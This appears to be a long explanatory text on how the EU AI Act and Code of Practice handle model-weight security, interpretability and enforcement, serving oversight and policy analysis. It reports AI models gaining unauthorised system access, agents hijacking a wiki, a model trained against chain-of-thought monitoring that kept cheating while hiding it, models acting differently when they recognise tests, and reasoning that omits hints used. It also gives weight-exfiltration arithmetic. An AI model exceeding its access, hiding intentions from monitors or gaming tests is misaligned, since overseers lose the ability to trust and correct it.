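In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a model's weights contain the results of the developer's spending on computation, data and research. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run the model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or under $5 per million.

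Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because the files are so large. At two bytes each, Rowan's 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes. An attacker with a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 11 minutes. If the company limits the data leaving its servers to one megabyte a second, copying them takes much longer:

800,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

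That gives the security team time to notice, but thieves might compress each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, and finish in just over two days. Because text is so compact, the same connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of answers a second. Some of the security experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

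Research secrets are harder to protect. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation can give some of them away. The report identifies 44 ways to steal them. Recital 115 mentions algorithms, but the Code of Practice concentrates on weights. Apart from its general rules on network security, the Code would do little to stop a competitor from learning how Rowan's developer trained the model and building a similar one.

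### The security goal

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. Providers begin by writing a Security Goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers they expect, based on their models' current and expected capabilities.

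Rowan's security goal would therefore have to cover criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Whether it must also cover foreign intelligence services depends on how much they would want the model. If Rowan could automate much of AI research, its developer would struggle to argue that states were unlikely to try to steal it.

The Code also treats the model as a possible insider, because it might copy its own weights to an outside computer or sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and an error in another company's test environment let the models reach the internet. The incidents did not involve stolen weights, but they show that a single configuration error can defeat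 a sandbox, the sealed environment in which the Code expects developers to keep their models.

### The measures and their substitutes

The Code's security appendix has five parts. Each lists objectives and the usual way to achieve them.

| Part | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filters, regular software updates |
| Stored weights | A register of every copy, encryption, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, restricted access to data centres |
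| Access to weights in use | Permissions for necessary people and software only, reviewed at least every six months; limits on output |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, intrusion detection, outside reviews |

A provider may replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the Code suggests confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it. If Rowan's chips do not support this technique, the company could run the model on a separate network that very few administrators can access, but it would have to explain why this protects the weights equally well.

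The company can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so an early version of Rowan may need less protection than the finished one.

The rules on outside testing are weaker for cybersecurity than for safety. The Code calls for independent security reviews only "as appropriate", to make up for inadequate in-house expertise. A large developer with a strong security team could therefore rely mainly on its own staff to attack its defences and report the results.

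### What the provider must write down

The provider's Framework outlines the security measures for each tier of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates this. One of its tiers begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the measures in its example may not be sufficient.

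The Model Report covers the security of a particular model. For Rowan, it must include:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures in place;
- an explanation of how they meet the goal, and how far they follow international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's;
- a justification for each substitute;
- any reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

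The company's explanation of how its measures meet its security goal matters more than the list of measures. If the goal includes protection against insiders, for example, the company has to explain what would stop an engineer who already has permission to use the weights from stealing them. Encryption alone would not, because the company's systems decrypt the weights for authorised users.

### Where the Code stands on RAND's scale

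RAND's scale has five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
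| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except those in production use; eight layers |

The final Code does not require any particular security level, but every Security Goal must cover roughly the same attackers as SL3. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an earlier template based on the third draft of the Code, set SL3 as the minimum.

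The measures in the Code's appendix do not all belong to one level either. The appendix includes confidential computing and tests of employees' integrity, which RAND places at SL4, but omits some SL3 measures, such as two independent layers of security and checks on the whole supply chain. A company could therefore apply everything in the appendix and still fall short of SL3. It would then have to add whatever else its goal requires.

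RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks rather than a standard for compliance. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The Code says providers should limit the number of people with the least restricted access, but gives no figure.

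### Should the Code require protection against states?

The Code does not explicitly require providers to defend against well-resourced states. A provider that does not defend against them must still explain in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The case for asking more of developers rests on what their models may soon be able to do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is written mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more inside the company than as products. The standard assumes attackers who could match the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a US national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI will increasingly help weaker attackers too. The lack of publicly known thefts by states is not very reassuring, because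 national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The main argument against requiring SL5 is feasibility. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies. Companies would also have to put security well ahead of convenience and availability. If the Code required SL5 before anyone could achieve it, developers might stop signing, or the AI Office might have to overlook violations.

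Another objection is that safety commitments could make a developer fall behind its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The company now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. A common EU rule would partly answer this objection because it would apply to competitors too. But the Code is voluntary, and the Act does not cover a developer that stays out of the EU market.

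SL4 would be a compromise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry, with protection even against a company's own chief executive. But the evidence for choosing any particular level is limited. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

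### What developers say about their own security

In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic says its protections for its stronger models are meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop:

- state programmes that specifically target the company;
- about ten other groups with state-level resources;
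- sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet invested enough in security to stop sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers. Its existing controls include limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee for access to model weights, and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices.

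These protections cover the criminals in SL3 but not all the insiders. They therefore may not fully meet the Code's requirement that every Security Goal include insider threats. Anthropic could reply that it covers unsophisticated insiders, and that the Code does not specify how capable the insiders must be. But employees with access to the weights are best placed to steal them, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask about this exclusion.

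Outside assessments have mostly examined companies' written policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares developers' policies with Commitment 6 and finds that Anthropic clearly defines which attackers its standard covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 10% for measurable containment targets, because the company offers only a vague estimate of the resources it should devote to them. These findings are compatible, since a company can define which attackers it wants to stop without setting a precise target for how well it must stop them, but neither finding establishes whether the defences work.

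Developers' actual security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also says some model weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The Code's register of copies should at least let a company find these copies.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, and the route stayed open for several weeks. This was unauthorised use rather than theft of the weights, but Commitment 6 covers both. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later admitted its February report had not considered these contractor platforms as a source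 of risk.

The models' growing hacking ability is also changing how developers think about security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the company's next report on the blog rud.is, cyber offence has no chapter of its own but accounts for more of the changes than any other subject, including some in the appendix on protecting model weights.

### Proving security without helping attackers

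A description of security measures detailed enough to convince the AI Office could also help an attacker decide where to begin, so the Code provides for different versions for officials and the public.

The AI Office gets access to the Framework and the Model Report with almost no redactions. It can specify a secure channel for the Model Report, and Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the information confidential. If the provider publishes a summary, it may remove details that would weaken its security.

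Rowan might say in its public summary that two people must approve any access to the weights. In its confidential report, it could add which systems enforce this rule and how its own testers once got around it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its February report, which describes ten controls but, for public safety, withholds some details of its two-person approval.

The public can therefore judge whether a company has chosen a sensible goal, but not whether it has met that goal. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything, but warns that when a company alone decides on its security, one team's unusual view of the threats could affect many people outside the company. Independent reviewers could help by publishing their conclusions without the details, but the Code does not always require independent reviews.

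Confidential filing also creates a new target for attackers. If the AI Office stores the reports of most leading developers, a single break-in could expose weaknesses at all of them. The Code requires providers to give the AI Office access to the Model Report, but not necessarily a copy. Officials could read the most sensitive parts on a system that the provider controls.

### When the duty ends

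Under the Code, a provider must protect a model until the provider securely deletes the weights or they become publicly available for download. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. A developer that plans an open release must still protect the weights until then, because a theft would take away its chance to finish testing or cancel the release.

The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. If in 2029 another company published the weights of a model that was better than Rowan at everything, thieves would gain little by stealing Rowan, so its developer could stop applying these measures.

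The comparison is harder if the free model is better overall but Rowan is better at hacking, because the Code does not specify which capabilities count. The Code calls for providers to interpret its rules in light of their purpose of reducing systemic risk, so Rowan's developer should keep protecting the model. Article 55 has no exemption for weaker models, so a provider that relies on the Code's exemption also needs the AI Office to accept that the remaining protection is adequate.

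RAND knows of at least one case in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. If thieves posted Rowan's weights online, the company's duty to protect them would appear to end, because the Code does not require that the company be the one to make them public. The company would still have to report the theft, and its other duties for Rowan would continue.

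## Does the Act require developers to explain how a model reaches its outputs?

The Act does not require the developer of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to explain how the model reaches its outputs. It requires more explanation for users of high-risk systems and the people those systems assess, but mostly of what an output means and how it affected a decision. One reason the European Commission gives for the Act is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether an employer treated an applicant unfairly.

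### Three meanings of interpretability

Researchers use "interpretability" to mean understanding which of a model's billions of internal calculations produced a particular answer. The term can also mean giving people who use an AI system at work enough information to interpret its output correctly, or giving people affected by a decision the reasons for it.

Suppose the tool that ranks job applicants gives a welder 62 points out of 100. A researcher would ask which calculations inside the model led to 62. The recruiter needs to know how to interpret the score. For instance, experienced recruiters might have considered 40% of applicants with similar scores suitable, and the tool might be unreliable for very short CVs. The welder wants to know why she didn't get an interview.

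Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. A nurse can use a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, and a full record of the tool's calculations would be useless to the welder.

### What Parliament asked for in 2023

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its negotiating position of 14 June, came closest to requiring interpretability in the researchers' sense. Parliament adopted it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. A new Article 28b would have required providers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls GPAI models, to design them for "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". Corrigibility is how readily people can correct, change or shut down a model.

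Providers of every foundation model, including open-source ones, had to meet this duty before release. They had to assess the six qualities by methods such as evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing. Article 28b did not specify what level of interpretability was appropriate, but providers had to take the state of the art into account. The article covered instructions for customers in a separate point, which suggests that "interpretability" here meant a property of the model itself.

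*The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, warned that the May 2023 draft would probably force models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 off the market immediately. The paper objected to the draft's whole article, but interpretability would have been among the hardest requirements to meet.

By late November the negotiators had a much weaker text. The Council presidency offered a compromise with "only very limited obligations" in a note to the member states, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). The compromise kept model evaluation, documentation, risk reduction and cybersecurity, but left out interpretability, predictability and corrigibility without explanation. Parliament's negotiators still wanted binding rules for the models with systemic risk. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European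 co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* lists the areas as cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental standards.

The compromise defined a model with systemic risk partly as one whose "outputs may not be known and understood" when the developer builds and releases it. The drafters treated this poor understanding as a reason for extra rules, but none of those rules required developers to understand their models better. The final definitions omit the quoted wording.

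| Quality in Article 28b | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Performance | Providers document evaluation results, unless the open-source exemption applies; the Act sets no required level |
| Predictability | No duty of its own; risk assessments of the most capable models may cover unexpected behaviour |
| Interpretability | No duty for models; providers document the reasons for their design choices |
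| Corrigibility | No duty of its own; the Code of Practice makes loss of control a compulsory risk to analyse |
| Safety | Providers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Cybersecurity | Providers of the most capable models protect the model and its infrastructure |

Parliament would have applied all six to every foundation model, but the final Act limits the safety and cybersecurity duties to the most capable ones. Even the presidency's compromise would have made every GPAI provider evaluate its model with standardised methods, which the Act now requires only for the most capable models.

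### What a high-risk system must tell its user

For high-risk systems, the Act uses "interpret" to describe what users do with a system's output. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these systems must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must therefore describe the system's capabilities and limitations, the circumstances that could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

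The instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that this item doesn't apply to a tool with no such ability. That argument is risky because the same article has a general requirement that users be able to use the output appropriately. The provider will have difficulty showing this if a recruiter can't tell whether a score of 62 was caused by missing experience or an unreadable document.

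artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* goes further than the article. It mentions concerns about opacity and says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Even so, a general account of the tool would probably be enough, such as what data it uses and how it compares a CV with the job description. The article itself asks only that deployers can interpret the output, and a recital cannot add a separate duty.

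### The right to an explanation

The third meaning, reasons for a decision, appears in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right has several conditions:

- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system with a use listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure;
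- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already provides the right, and no lawful exception applies.

If a high-risk medical device misread a patient's scan, the patient would not normally have this right, because such devices are high-risk under Annex I rather than Annex III.

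The welder clearly has a case once the rules for recruitment tools apply. It is less certain whether she has one already. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements the AI Omnibus postponed, but an employer could argue that the high-risk rules for recruitment start only in December 2027.

The employer might tell her that the tool ranked her 48th of 60 applicants, that a recruiter read only the top ten CVs, and that the job required a certificate the tool did not find in hers. This explains the tool's role and the main elements of the decision without anyone looking inside the model. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people should also learn the system's purpose and the specific data it used, so that they can recognise a violation of their rights and challenge it. Article 86 doesn't list those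 items, but if the tool had overlooked a certificate that was in her CV, she couldn't detect the mistake from an explanation that left out the data.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers a similar right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that lawyers long disagreed about whether that right existed, and that an adviser to the Court of Justice thought it covered both the method and the reasons for a result. The Court largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about a woman whose phone company refused her a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

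The employer could test this by adding the certificate to the welder's CV and running the tool again. If she rises from 48th to 9th, the missing certificate was decisive, at least for her. If she stays at 48th, the employer has given her the wrong reason. The GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions, but Article 86 of the Act also covers decisions that a recruiter makes using the tool's ranking.

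### What remains for general-purpose models

For general-purpose AI models, *Annex XI* requires the provider to record its key design choices and the reasons for them. The provider of Linden, the 70-billion-parameter model, might write that it chose this size so that customers could run the model cheaply. This would explain the engineers' decision, but not why Linden gives a particular answer.

The same sentence of the annex requires "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Read literally, this would be an enormous interpretability duty for a large model, because nobody can state the relevance of each of 70 billion parameters. The requirement makes more sense for a small statistical model with, for example, one weight for income and another for age. For a large model, the words "as applicable" leave room for a general description, and an authority would have trouble insisting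 on more.

The Code of Practice covers model internals mainly in its rules on access for outside evaluators. The summary in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists "model activations, gradients, logits, chains-of-thought" as examples. Activations are the values inside the model as it processes text. Gradients measure how a small change in one value would affect the result, and logits are the scores the model gives to each possible next token.

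The Code also covers written reasoning. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" as one of several safety measures a provider can choose, along with filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages.

None of this requires the provider to understand its model to any particular degree. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires state-of-the-art methods for many steps of the risk assessment. If examining a model's internals became the best way to detect deception, the AI Office could argue that a provider who skipped it had not done a proper assessment. The strength of that argument would depend on how well the methods work.

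### What researchers can see inside a model

In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a simplified copy made of "features", internal patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced how the features affected one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

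The replacement test matters more than the diagram because anyone can draw a plausible diagram of a model's reasoning. The test showed that this diagram correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the model. The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the simplified copy may work differently from the original.

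Google DeepMind researchers reported a less encouraging result the same year, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They used sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training examples. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier that reads the activations directly, did better. The probe can flag requests that look harmful but gives little idea of how the model represents harm.

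A method can therefore be useful for safety without explaining how a model reaches its outputs. In another example, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then behaved worse in some cases. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. Apollo Research (2026) mentions similar work on the later Mythos Preview and argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals because it may recognise a test without writing that down.

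### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A model's chain of thought is easier to read than its activations, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. For example, Lindsey's team found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the one.

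Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

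Both models mentioned the hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions, so difficulty alone does not make written reasoning more reliable. It may be more reliable when the model cannot do the task without writing out its steps. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a long task may force it to work in writing. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, found that models had great difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor on such tasks. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a planned cyberattack than of a small bias in ranking CVs. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

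Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure from this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

### What the AI Office could ask for now

Uuk reported in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models becoming harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act does not require models to stay easy to monitor, but providers must assess the risk of losing control of a model, which may be greater if people can no longer monitor it.

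The developer of Rowan, the 400-billion-parameter model, could answer such a question by repeating the hint test on every version. Suppose that in 1,000 cases where a hint changed the answer, an early version mentioned the hint 40% of the time and the finished model 25% of the time. That 15-point drop is far larger than the sampling error of about 3 points, so Rowan's reasoning has become less informative. The developer should also state whether it penalised the model for the contents of its reasoning during training, because this could explain the drop.

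The AI Office could also ask for the error rates of any probe the company relies on. Suppose Rowan handles ten million tasks a day and does something harmful in one of every 10,000. A probe that catches 95% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct alarms

0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The probe could still be useful for choosing which tasks to examine more closely, but a report that gave only the 95% would be misleading.

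Some of these checks require outsiders to read or change Rowan's internals, and that access makes the model easier to steal or tamper with. To reduce that risk, the company could have evaluators work on its computers.

### Would a binding duty help?

Supporters of a binding duty can point out that developers earn more from making a model more capable than from understanding it better, although better understanding benefits everyone who might suffer from its failures. A legal duty would give interpretability teams a stronger claim on staff and computing power. Apollo Research adds that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify safety claims about loss of control. Legal pressure has worked in a similar case, since the leading developers published their first training summaries only as enforcement approached.

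That comparison is imperfect because the developers already knew what data they had used and only had to disclose it, whereas nobody yet knows how to explain most of what a large model does. The threat of a fine cannot guarantee that developers will learn how. A strict duty to explain outputs could have kept every large model off the EU market, as Fieldfisher feared in 2023, while a vague one would let developers decide what counts as a sufficient explanation.

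Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office already has to enforce the Code's safety rules even though providers partly set the definitions those rules depend on. Providers decide what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The problem would be worse if the rules required interpretability. A company could file hundreds of pages of diagrams and fluent explanations, and an official would have no way to tell which of them described the model. If the company trained its models to produce reassuring explanations, the documents might even become less accurate.

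But some explanations can be checked. The Texas example was convincing because the researchers changed the model and correctly predicted its new answer. A narrow duty could require providers of the most capable models to examine a few dangerous behaviours, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, and to predict what happens when an independent evaluator alters the relevant features. Providers would report which predictions succeeded, which failed, and how much of the behaviour they could not explain.

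This would leave most of Rowan's outputs unexplained, so it falls well short of what Article 28b seemed to require. It is still a better basis for a legal duty than "appropriate levels" of interpretability, because an evaluator could show that the provider was wrong.

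## Who checks the documents, and what happens if they are false or missing?

No authority has to approve a GPAI model's documents before the model goes on sale, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own files. Others can check the documents only afterwards, and some groups see much more than others. The table shows what each group is entitled to see, though a provider may publish more.

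| Document | Public | Firms building on the model | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model documentation | No | Shorter version | Full version, on request | Some fields, often rounded, on request |
| Framework and Model Report (Code signatories) | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | The same summaries | Almost everything | No routine access |
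| Serious incident reports | No | No | Yes | Where appropriate |
| Technical file of a high-risk system | No | Their own file | On request, for systems it supervises | On request |

The software firm that builds its hiring tool on Linden can therefore see less about the model than the authority that inspects the tool, because the authority can obtain Linden's entry on measures against bias.

### What Article 78 keeps confidential

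Article 78 applies to the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else who helps apply the Act, such as an outside expert who tests a model. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as security interests and investigations. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it against attack and delete it once they no longer need it.

Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings. If the AI Office learned from Rowan's Model Report that a jailbreak defeated the model's safeguards, it could warn hospitals without publishing the report. EU law also makes exceptions to trade secret protection, for example when someone reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

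Outsiders struggle to judge whether a provider met its duties because reports are filed confidentially. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed in time without knowing the date.

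### AI Office or national authority?

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on GPAI models, and it acts through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems. If the authority inspecting the hiring tool cannot get the information it needs about Linden, it can ask the AI Office to use its powers over the model's provider.

The AI Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of some AI systems. According to the European Commission, the office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying GPAI model, and systems in the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that EU institutions use.

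CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive role. They include AI in products covered by Annex I, certain high-risk systems in Annex III, and systems for law enforcement, border management, the courts and some financial institutions.

The AI Office would therefore supervise the chatbot that Rowan's developer sells. A national authority would supervise the hiring tool, because different companies made the model and the system. National authorities would also supervise a diagnostic program in a scanner, even if the company that made the program had trained its model.

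Under Article 99, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for giving false, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or notified body is lower, at €7.5 million or 1%. Large companies face whichever figure is higher and small ones whichever is lower. These fines largely don't apply to the hiring tool until December 2027, when the documentation duties start.

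### The AI Office's powers over model providers

The law firm WSGR reports that the AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and may hold more of them now that it has formal powers. If a dialogue does not resolve its concerns, the office can use those powers, which become more intrusive at each stage.

#### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false answer. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for the reply's contents.

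A misleading answer is an infringement by itself. Suppose the AI Office asks Rowan's developer for all its results on the 200 hacking tasks. The company sends the run in which Rowan solved 54% and leaves out a later one in which it solved 71%. If the company acted intentionally or negligently, the Commission could fine it for the incomplete answer even if Rowan's safeguards were adequate.

It is less clear whether a provider can be fined for misleading information in documents it sends without a formal request. The sentence in Article 101 that covers misleading information begins with requests under Article 91, so a provider could argue that the whole sentence applies only to answers to those requests. A provider that sends a false Model Report might still be breaching its duty to assess risks, but the Commission would have to prove that breach. The AI Office can avoid this argument by formally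 requesting the same information.

Missing documents are simpler. A provider that never wrote its technical documentation has breached Article 53, and the Commission can fine it for that.

#### Evaluation of the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the documents are not enough. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. An evaluation may follow a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to do the work, and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

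The evaluators could give Rowan the same 200 hacking tasks. If it solved 70% instead of the reported 54%, the 16-point gap would be too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points. The gap still would not prove that the company lied, because the evaluators might have used better tools or allowed more time.

#### Required measures and withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. As a last resort, it can make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These demands are called "requests" in the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

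A provider can also offer commitments. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. If Rowan's developer offered to restrict access to the strongest hacking features to vetted security firms, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter.

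Withdrawal applies only within the EU, so Rowan could stay on sale in the United States. Withdrawal would also have little effect on an openly released model that people have already downloaded.

#### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose Rowan's developer has a turnover of €40 billion and Linden's provider has one of €20 million:

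Rowan: 3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion, so the maximum is €1.2 billion

Linden: 3% × €20 million = €600,000, so the maximum is €15 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. For Linden's provider, it equals nine months' turnover. Article 101 has no equivalent of the rule in Article 99 that caps small companies' fines at the lower figure.

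A small provider's main protection is that any fine must be proportionate. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. It must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider before deciding. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

According to Christoph, a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. The percentage is lower than the maximum under the GDPR (4%) or the Digital Services Act (6%).

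### Enforcement since August 2026

When its powers took effect, the AI Office opened three reporting channels. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report a provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. People who work with a provider of systems or models can use the whistleblower tool. Companies that build on a GPAI model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel.

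The whistleblower tool may be the best way to discover a false document, because only someone inside Rowan's developer would know about the missing 71% result. None of the three channels suits a photographer who thinks a training summary is false, because she doesn't work with the provider or build on its model, and the public tool covers AI systems rather than models.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mätzler writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but may not answer misleadingly. A model provider that declines could still be fined, because Article 101 also allows fines for failing to comply.

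Agence Europe reports that more than 30 providers received requests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published training summaries.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about particular incidents because it found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In late November Uuk described a request to both companies for additional information, which may have been a second request or a later report of the first.

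On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or January, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information.

Four months without a fine is not unusual for EU enforcement. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has moved at a similar speed so far, although a dangerous model can do harm much faster than the Office can investigate it.

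### Does the Act reach a model before release?

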